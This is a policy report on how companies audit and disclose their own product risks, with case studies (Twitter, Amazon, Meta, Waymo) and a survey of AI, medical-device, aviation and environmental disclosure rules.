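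### How forced disclosure can discourage testing

If a law orders companies to publish whatever they find, a company may decide not to look for bad results. In the example with 200 companies, an untested company earns 41.4. If it tests, it can publish a good result or hide a bad one, and it will earn about 58.6 on average, so it would pay up to 17 points for a test. If the law made every tested company publish, buyers would know that silent companies had not tested and would pay them 50. A tested company would also earn 50 on average, so testing would bring it no gain in sales.

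*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses a fuller version in which companies set their own prices. In this version, companies still have some reason to test when they must publish the results, because they can adjust their prices to them, but they test less than when they can stay silent. Either rule can be better for society, because compulsory publication gives consumers more of what companies know but gives companies less reason to find things out. BSA, the software trade association, in effect used this weaker incentive as an argument against mandatory disclosure. For a similar reason, the FDA long had a policy of not reading device makers' internal audit reports.

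The effect depends on the rules for compensation. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules have the same effect if buyers can count on full compensation, because those buyers no longer need to know the risk. This finding offers little reassurance about AI, since many of the people a faulty system harms are not its buyers, and no developer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

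A government could avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as their publication, but knowing which tests to require is difficult, even for familiar products. US rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and make mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance but not for the toxicity of the smoke. Choosing tests for AI models is harder because regulators know far less about them than about mattresses.

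Economists disagree about how much the loss of testing matters. Using an earlier model, Shavell (1994) found in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that sellers should have to disclose. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports that this conclusion does not hold if owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure is then the better rule under certain conditions. AI developers usually know more than their customers before any formal test.

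In all these models, a test serves mainly to inform buyers. Developers also test to find faults they can fix, and they would still have that reason if they had to publish the results. A duty to publish would most likely discourage research into harms that a company cannot fix, or could fix only by giving up revenue.

### The reasons companies give

Fear of lawsuits is probably the most justified reason for secrecy. An audit that finds a fault proves that the company knew about it, and a jury may punish a company more for ignoring a danger it knew about than for missing one. But companies can also be sued for failing to warn customers, and a hidden report that later comes out looks worse than a published one, as Philips found with its breathing machines.

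Protecting trade secrets justifies less secrecy than companies tend to claim. A rival could use a detailed account of how a model was trained, but it could do little with the rate at which a smile detector fails for older customers. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM gives outside researchers enough detail to reproduce its training data and lets outsiders such as auditors see that data. None of the other 12 companies in the study does either. IBM sells mainly to businesses and isn't racing to build the most capable model, so OpenAI might not be able to do the same without a disadvantage. Still, IBM's example shows that a company can share such information and stay in business.

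Security concerns can justify withholding some test details, but they can't explain why companies withhold information on many other subjects. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact, including energy use, carbon emissions and water use, and it is hard to see how this information would help an attacker.

Companies also fear bad press, with some justification. A developer that publishes an honest error rate gives journalists something to report, while a rival that never ran the test gets no coverage. The lack of common measures makes this worse. Suppose Company X reports that its smile detector misses 6 percent of older customers' smiles, and a competitor reports 3 percent after testing only in bright light. Company X looks twice as bad, even though its product may be better. This is a good reason to publish the test method along with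 the result, or to have an outsider test both products, rather than to publish nothing.

### What lawyers can keep out of court

In a US lawsuit, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege is an exception that lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if their purpose was to get legal advice. The privilege covers the communication, not the underlying facts. If an engineer at Company X writes to the company's lawyer that the detector misses older customers' smiles, the other side can't read the message, but it can still ask the engineer under oath whether the detector misses them.

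A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepared because they expected litigation. This protection is weaker because a judge can order a company to hand over factual material that the other side badly needs and can't get elsewhere.

Neither rule covers an ordinary internal audit. Companies have therefore argued for a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would protect candid reviews simply because they benefit the public. A federal court in Washington accepted a version of this idea in 1970, when it protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about a patient's death. Courts have disagreed about the privilege ever since, and many refuse to recognise it. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected it for a shipping company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have many other reasons to prevent accidents and would continue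 the reviews anyway. The court thus directly addressed the worry about discouraging tests, but it had no data on how many reviews companies had quietly stopped doing.

Congress has given lenders a narrow privilege to keep the results of some self-tests private. A bank that tests whether its staff discriminate, for instance by sending in people who pose as borrowers, can withhold the results from regulators and applicants if it takes steps to correct any likely violation it finds. It loses the privilege if it uses the results to defend itself. AI developers have no general equivalent, but the lending rule is a sensible model because it protects only companies that act on what they find.

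Without such a rule, lawyers advise companies to bring AI tests under attorney-client privilege. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that privilege depends on the test's main purpose. It is most likely to apply when lawyers need the results to advise on a specific law, such as when testers check a hiring system for bias against groups that discrimination law protects. Privilege is harder to claim for general performance tests.

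A 2026 ruling has given companies more reason to have their lawyers direct bias testing. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accuses the software company Workday of supplying screening tools that discriminate, which Workday denies. A federal magistrate judge in California decided that Workday could withhold bias-testing data generated at its lawyers' direction, according to Favro in *AI Governance*. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, but companies will probably copy the arrangement.

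Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* warns that a company can't make existing material privileged by sending it to a lawyer. The cases it draws on concerned documents people had prepared with AI tools, not AI audits, but the same principle would apply to an engineer who ran a bias test, disliked the result and forwarded it to the legal department.

A company can run one set of tests for its lawyers and another for its engineers, but a court may not treat them as separate. In 2020, a judge ordered Capital One to hand over a report that its lawyers had commissioned from the security firm Mandiant after a data breach. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work, and the judge found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

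This creates a conflict for internal auditors. A report is easier to keep privileged when fewer people see it, but an audit helps only if its findings reach the people who can change the product. If Company X's lawyers withhold the finding about older customers, its engineers may train the next version on the same photographs. The design history file will also be missing its most important test.

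A company can waive privilege and publish its findings whenever it likes. But in court it usually can't rely on the favourable part of a privileged audit and withhold the rest. A company that expects to use its tests in its defence therefore has a reason to keep at least some of them outside the privilege.

### Four companies and their findings

In May 2021, Twitter published an unflattering audit of its automatic photo-cropping software. Users had noticed the previous September that the software seemed to prefer white faces to Black ones, and Twitter had replied that it tested for bias before launch and found none. Its researchers then ran a larger test, pairing faces to see which one the software kept. They found an 8 percent departure from equal treatment in favour of women over men, and a 4 percent departure in favour of white people over Black people. Twitter concluded that people should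 crop their own pictures, and released the code so that others could repeat the analysis.

Publishing did Twitter relatively little harm in this case. The accusation was already public, the company was already replacing the feature, and cropping photographs did not bring in much money. Twitter still went further than most companies would have. That August it paid outsiders to look for more biases in the same software, and in October it published a study showing that its ranking system amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. Most of the team behind this work lost their jobs in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company.

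Amazon did not publish its findings about an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. In October 2018 Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project, reported that Amazon had realised by 2015 that the tool was biased against women. Engineers had trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They corrected it for particular words but couldn't be sure it would not discriminate in other ways, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

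The internal check worked fairly well, since the company found a serious fault and abandoned the product. But other companies were developing similar tools and could have learned from the failure three years sooner. The case fits Dye's explanation closely, because nobody outside Amazon knew that the test existed and so nobody could think worse of the company for not reporting the results.

Meta has studied the effects of its products more than most technology companies, and much of what the public knows about that research comes from leaks and lawsuits. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite reports that the company, then called Facebook, suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave thousands of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and to US authorities. One slide, from 2019, read "We make body image issues worse for one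 in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had body image issues, and that on most other issues more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. After the Journal's reporting, the company published two of the slide decks with its own notes.

In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had discouraged research into the safety of children using its virtual-reality headsets, partly in response to Haugen's leak. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since 2022. In October a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect some advice from Meta's lawyers to its researchers about limiting or removing findings on harm to teenagers. The judge found enough evidence to apply the exception for legal advice used to further a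 crime or fraud. Meta disagreed and said it had not destroyed any research.

In November 2025, court filings by US school districts described a Meta study from 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta had ended the project without publishing the result. It said the method was flawed because participants' existing opinions of Facebook could have affected their answers. That objection is reasonable, but a company could publish a result together with its objections so that outsiders could judge both.

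Internal documents also featured in trials in 2026. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their products. Meta said it would appeal. Other executives could conclude from these cases that they should act on their researchers' warnings, or that they should avoid commissioning the research. If the employees' account is right, Meta itself had moved towards avoiding such research by 2025.

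Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has good results and publishes them often. In 2025 its researchers reported that in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than expected for human drivers on the same kinds of roads. Outsiders can check much of the analysis because the company puts the data online and federal rules require it to report crashes to the government. The theory of unraveling predicts roughly this behavior from a company with the best results.

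Waymo has been less open about other information. In January 2022 it sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application, including details of how its cars handle emergencies, arguing that these were trade secrets. A judge sided with the company that February. Waymo's crash statistics, even if accurate, also leave out dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In late 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, documented at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and the company then recalled its software.

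### What AI developers disclose overall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best long-run measure of how much AI developers publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of its training data to its models' effects on society.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
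| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Reports from the companies | Reports from 7 companies; researchers gathered the rest |

The averages exaggerate both the one-year improvement in transparency and the sharp fall that followed. In 2023 the researchers looked only for information that was already public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators but let companies disclose new information in reports they submitted. On average they disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise. Some of that information consisted only of a statement that the company did not use human workers to create training data.

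For 2025 the researchers scored four companies for the first time, all of which finished in the bottom half. They also replaced many of the indicators and made several others stricter, so a company could have lost points without changing what it disclosed. But some companies had become less open, as Wan and colleagues found when they looked at AI21 Labs' disclosure of its energy use. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer. The researchers do not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December.

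The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral had submitted reports in 2024 but left the researchers to compile them in 2025. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so part of the decline in scores may reflect less effort on the index rather than more secrecy, though customers and journalists can't find the information in either case.

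IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs had an average score of 78, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. These scores do not look like the result of unraveling, because if buyers punished silence, the middle group would be under pressure to catch up with the leaders. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

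Customers may explain some of the difference. The three leaders sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments ask questions and can choose another supplier. On the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, the four business-focused companies in the index scored about five times as many points as the rest. This fits the idea that withholding information hurts a company only when buyers notice, but four companies are too few to rule out other explanations, such as less controversial training data.

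Buyers who do pay attention can still lose track of what they are using, because developers change models after release. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose about such changes. The developers averaged 44.4 percent of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

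## What the law requires companies to assess, file and publish

Few governments make AI companies publish their internal findings. Most relevant laws require a company to assess its own product and either keep the result or show it to officials. Where a law requires publication, the company usually writes the published version itself. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026, with medical devices and airlines for comparison.

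| Law or programme | Assess | File or show to officials | Publish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical-device rule | Makers audit their own quality systems | Inspectors may read the reports | No | In force since 2 February 2026 |
| US airline flight-data programme | Airlines may join | Airlines share safety trends | Only in limited cases, such as summaries without names | Protected since 2003 |
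| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Most providers check their own systems | Authorities can demand the technical file | A register entry, but not the technical file | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories assess each model's most serious risks | A report on each model | A summary, in some cases | Voluntary; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
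| California's SB 53 | Large developers follow their own frameworks | Summaries of risk from internal use; serious incidents | The framework and a report on each new model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Serious incidents | The framework and model reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US health-software rule | Developers describe predictive tools | No routine filing of the descriptions | Descriptions go to customers | Applied from January 2025; officials proposed dropping it that December |
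| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor tests hiring tools | No | A summary of the results | Enforced since July 2023 |

### Checking one's own product

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal requirements for companies to check their own AI. These requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must carry out a conformity assessment before it sells such a system. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider does the assessment itself, through "internal control", without an outside certifier.

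Suppose a company wants to sell a hiring tool in Europe. Its staff first check that the company's quality-management system, which includes its procedures for design, testing and data, meets the Act's requirements. They then use the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the rules on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Finally, they confirm that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after release match the documentation.

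If the tool passes, Company X signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years, and repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. Job applicants could look up the tool's purpose and read the declaration in the database, but not the technical documentation, which contains the test results. The authorities could demand that documentation.

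Providers of biometric software, such as face recognition, can use internal control only if they have fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise, an outside certifier called a notified body must examine the system. AI in medical devices and some other regulated products goes through the usual procedure for those products, which often also involves a notified body.

A company that checks itself needs a clear criterion, but the Act often provides only a general one. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. The EU expected technical standards to supply the detail, but they were not ready in time. This was the main reason for postponing the rules, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for stand-alone systems,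 such as hiring tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Cooley explains that a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Company X would therefore have a reason to launch its hiring tool before the deadline and then put off a redesign, even one that made the tool fairer.

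A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register, but the European Parliament and the member states kept the requirement and agreed to a simpler form. Outsiders can see from the entry that a provider has exempted itself and can question that decision, though the entry does not prove that the decision was right.

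### When inspectors read the audit

US medical-device makers have long had to audit their own quality systems, but the FDA used to leave the reports unread in routine inspections. According to FDA (2007), its guide for inspectors, the policy was meant to encourage "candid and meaningful" audits. Inspectors could ask a company to confirm in writing that it had done its audits and corrected the problems. They could still obtain the reports in litigation, under a warrant or in some investigations of clinical trials, and they could always read the required records of product failures.

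When the FDA proposed ending the exemption in 2022, manufacturers and others objected, and several warned that audit reports might become less complete or less useful if inspectors could read them. The FDA replied in the preamble to its 2024 rule that foreign regulators already had access to such reports, and that companies kept them in the normal course of business. Its own inspectors could already see much of the underlying material, including complaints and the corrective actions that followed an audit.

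This answers the complaint about extra work better than the complaint about candour. If makers wrote frank reports that foreign regulators could read, they might do the same for the FDA, but the agency offered no evidence that those reports had been frank. It said only that strong internal audits were fundamental to a "culture of quality", which it expected companies to embrace.

The exemption that kept internal audit reports from FDA inspectors ended on 2 February 2026. Inspectors may also read records from before that date, according to the FDA's Q&A page *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). These include reports that some auditors wrote when they expected the agency not to read them.

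At a public briefing in April, FDA (2026) officials said they expected to review internal audits during a company's first routine inspection and during inspections before approval of the highest-risk devices. In other inspections, whether they review the audits depends on what the inspector finds. For example, if design faults had led to a major recall, the inspector might check how the company had audited its design process. The officials added that an outside certifier's audit can inform a company's internal audit but cannot replace it.

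*FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rule by early May. A Johnson & Johnson lawyer said the company was training staff about the change and being "more careful" with the language in its audits so that they presented the context accurately. This could make the reports more precise or less frank. Another lawyer thought it was too early to tell. One way to find out is to compare how many serious problems the same companies' auditors recorded before and after the change.

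Inspectors have found problems that internal auditors could also look for. Craven (2026), in *FDA officials say risk management is biggest hurdle for inspections under QMSR*, quotes one official who often saw companies copy the wording of the regulation, sign it and use it as their procedure. Another visited a factory where, according to the risk assessment, every unit would be checked, and found one person doing all the checks for a 12-hour shift. An auditor who read only the documents would have missed the second problem.

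The FDA posted its first two warning letters under the new rule in August. *The QMSR is Here* (Mullen and Petrikovsky, 2026) reports that both criticised risk management. Linemaster Switch Corporation had not specified who was responsible for it or how complaints should feed into it, and Koven Technologies had left potential risks out of its files. The FDA was therefore judging what the risk files contained as well as whether they existed. Neither criticism shows whether inspectors used the companies' internal audits.

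Device makers can no longer keep their audits from the FDA, but they can still mostly keep them from competitors, journalists and customers. The FDA's disclosure rules protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information in the records it receives. The public may learn of a fault from a warning letter, but will not normally see the audit report.

### Protected reports from airlines

US aviation regulators obtain some of their safety data by promising to keep it confidential. Many airlines analyse data from flight recorders to find dangerous trends, such as frequent unsteady approaches to a particular runway. Airlines used to let the Federal Aviation Administration look at the results only on their own premises, because if the agency had taken copies, anyone could have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

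Congress allowed the FAA to withhold such information in 1996. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) put this into practice. Before it protects a type of information, the FAA must find that:

- companies provide it voluntarily
- it concerns safety or security
- disclosure would discourage companies from providing it
- it helps the FAA do its job
- withholding it is consistent with the FAA's duties.

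Some commenters on the proposal argued that the public needed to see how the FAA dealt with dangers, and that the rule would help airlines hide them. Others wanted the FAA to make reporting compulsory. The agency answered that companies legally required to report tend to provide "exactly what is required and nothing more". It also argued that the rule would give airlines no new way to hide problems, because it would bring in information the agency would not otherwise receive.

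The second argument works only if the FAA could not have obtained the data by ordering airlines to provide it. The first is more persuasive for this kind of information, because a regulator can't list every early sign of danger in advance. FAA experts can also question an airline's analysts about their findings, which would be impossible with an anonymous report.

The FAA gave flight data this protection in a 2003 order, which it updated as *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022). An airline that joins the programme must correct the dangerous trends it finds and tell the FAA how. The agency can then use later data to check whether the correction worked. The programme has led to changes in pilot training, air-traffic control and published landing procedures.

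The protection does not stop the FAA from publishing summaries without names to justify a new rule or warn others about a widespread problem. The FAA can also release information to fix a continuing danger or to support a criminal investigation. The protection does not cover information the FAA gets from another source, even if the facts are the same.

AI developers might share near misses more readily under a similar promise. But an airline that joins the programme must already meet compulsory rules on its aircraft, pilots and maintenance. Most AI products aren't subject to comparable rules, so a confidential programme would leave the public relying much more on what companies chose to report.

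### Reports on general-purpose models

Under the EU's Code of Practice, officials get a fuller account of a model than the public does. Signatories that develop models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable general-purpose models, send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. The report describes the model, the company's risk assessment and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

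The company normally gives the AI Office the model report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can accept a short delay if the company provides an interim report. The company has to update the report when its reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold. Under a separate commitment, it must assign the internal oversight and assurance roles that resemble the three lines.

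Signatories publish summaries of these documents only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders therefore can't easily compare a company's private report with its system card. A company might admit a weakness to the AI Office and describe it more gently in public.

Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act still requires a company that refuses, as Meta did, to show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Cooley notes that the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026 despite the delay for high-risk systems. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

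### Publication in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report states the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, and describes the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk roughly as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could therefore comply without publishing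 anything about how its chatbot affects lonely users.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public-records law does not apply to these filings. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies.

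Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Disclosing a redaction is better than silently omitting the information, because readers at least know that something is missing.

SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding but lets the company decide what to promise. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke both the new law and its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

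The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. A lawsuit could still embarrass a company or reveal internal documents. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague frameworks, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act drops the prohibition and relies on published frameworks and reports. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation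 and $3 million for later ones.

Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. A budget bill in Congress included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In an executive order that December, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless Congress or a court decides otherwise. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, developers could go back to deciding for themselves what to publish.

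### Model cards for health software

In health care, the federal government has moved away from requiring documentation. Since January 2025, a rule for certified electronic health records has required developers to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, training data and testing. Developers must also report how well the tool works for different groups, if they know. A hospital could use this information to check whether a sepsis prediction tool had been tested on patients like its own.

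These "model cards" go to the hospitals and clinicians who use the software, not to the public. Developers must also publish a summary of how they manage the risks of their predictive tools, but the summary doesn't have to include the tools' error rates.

In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the model-card requirement, as part of a plan to cut more than half of the certification criteria for health software. It argued that the requirements burdened developers for too little benefit. Low use by doctors would be weak evidence that the cards are useless, because a hospital's purchasing team may need to read a card only once. But if purchasing teams don't read the cards either, developers have little reason to write them well.

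### New York City's independent audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use certain automated tools to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 24% divided by 40%, or 0.6. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The audit does not cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks good employees.

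Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating it, although applicants could use the published figure in a discrimination claim.

Few employers appear to publish the required documents. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions. An employer can decide that its managers give other information at least as much weight as the tool's output, and then publish nothing.

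When an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has no such tool, has exempted itself or is breaking the law. The EU reduces this problem by requiring providers to record their exemptions in a register, but New York City has no equivalent register.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's consumer agency had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know about, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

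### Why few laws require more

An auditor can't judge a system without a standard, which gives legislators a practical reason to hesitate. The EU postponed its rules for this reason, and US bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 model-risk guidance because it was changing too quickly. A legislature could write its own standard, but New York City's experience suggests that a narrow measure can leave out much of what matters.

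Regulators also need staff who can understand the results, because a duty to file reports mainly creates paperwork if the regulator can't check them. The FDA has inspectors, legal powers and decades of experience with device makers' records. A city consumer agency enforces many unrelated laws and may have nobody who can tell whether an employer has classified its software correctly.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. A start-up might struggle to pay for an annual outside audit that a large developer could easily afford. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by limiting who is covered. California's main duties apply only above its revenue threshold, and the EU's 2026 changes simplified documentation for more small and medium-sized companies. But size is an imperfect guide to risk, because a small company's hiring tool can reject as many applicants as a large company's.

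When the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked for views on AI accountability in 2023, many companies and trade groups preferred self-assessment. They argued that developers understood their systems best and that compulsory audits would be premature without standards. Some also feared that companies would become less candid. Polinsky and Shavell's finding that compulsory publication can discourage testing partly supports this argument, but it applies less when companies must show the results only to a regulator.

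Other commenters told NTIA that voluntary checks were not enough, because a company can choose an easy test, ignore a bad result or stop testing. Supporters of compulsory audits also thought the legal duty should come before standards, since it would create demand for auditors and give them a reason to agree on methods. In March 2024 NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI where needed.

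Financial auditing partly supports this view. In the 1930s, Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to provide independently audited accounts, about forty years before the present US accounting standards board existed. But accounting was already a profession with shared methods, and Congress created a new regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to enforce the rules. New York City required audits without a comparable profession or an enforcer with the necessary expertise. A legislature that wants mandatory AI audits to work would need to pay for inspectors as well as pass the requirement.

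## Whether self-auditing changes what companies do

An internal audit protects people only if the company acts on the findings. The best studies of whether companies do this come from pollution control, where researchers can compare what a company reports with the pollution it releases.

Few self-checking programmes have been evaluated, even in older industries. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 2004 US government review, which noted that the workplace-safety regulator lacked the data to fully assess its voluntary programmes, one of which had been running since 1982.

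### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

Large industrial companies often can't obey pollution law without auditing themselves. Occidental Petroleum's plants in Texas, for example, had 140,000 points where gas might leak. But a company that looks for violations creates evidence that a regulator or a court could use against it. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to reduce this deterrent with its Audit Policy.

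An EPA fine has two parts. One takes away whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by not buying a filter. The other, the "gravity" component, punishes the violation. The EPA waives the whole gravity component if the company finds the violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60, takes steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperates throughout. If the company finds the violation in some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA reduces the gravity component by 75 percent. Repeated violations don't qualify, nor do those that have caused or may cause serious harm.

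By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA cited these figures as a sign of success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared 137 Audit Policy cases, containing about 3,400 violations, with thousands of ordinary EPA cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the violations in the Audit Policy cases but 17 percent in the ordinary ones. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 600 violations, 511 of them failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

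Three cases contributed 1,493 of the 3,400 violations, so a few companies could have distorted the comparison. But even if all the violations in those cases were reporting failures, about 85 percent of the rest were too. A reporting failure can be serious, as when firefighters don't know what a warehouse contains. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines that the EPA proposed before any reduction, which also suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious.

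The policy's exclusion of harmful violations probably explains part of this difference. Some companies may also have found serious violations and fixed them without telling anyone. If so, the self-audits would have worked even though the disclosure policy did not. The EPA's case files can't show how often this happened.

Toffel and Short used Clean Air Act compliance records to study what happened after companies reported themselves. Regulators then scrutinised the self-reporting facilities less, especially those with good past records, and the facilities' compliance records improved.

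This is encouraging, but companies chose whether to report, so those that did may already have been improving. Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may also be more lenient towards a company that has reported itself. That would improve its record without reducing its pollution.

In a related study, Toffel and Short found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Other research has found no such effect. If Toffel and Short are right, a regulator that relied on self-reporting and cut its own inspections could end up with fewer reports.

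### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The US chemical industry's main trade association created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as encouragement without coercion, and when researchers studied the programme about a decade later, the association had not expelled anyone for poor performance.

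The codes prescribed actions for companies to take but set no targets for the results. One code required continuing reductions in waste of no specified size, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

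The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care helped, but it doesn't establish that the programme made members worse. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully than other companies did. The study did not cover the programme's other aims, such as preparing for accidents.

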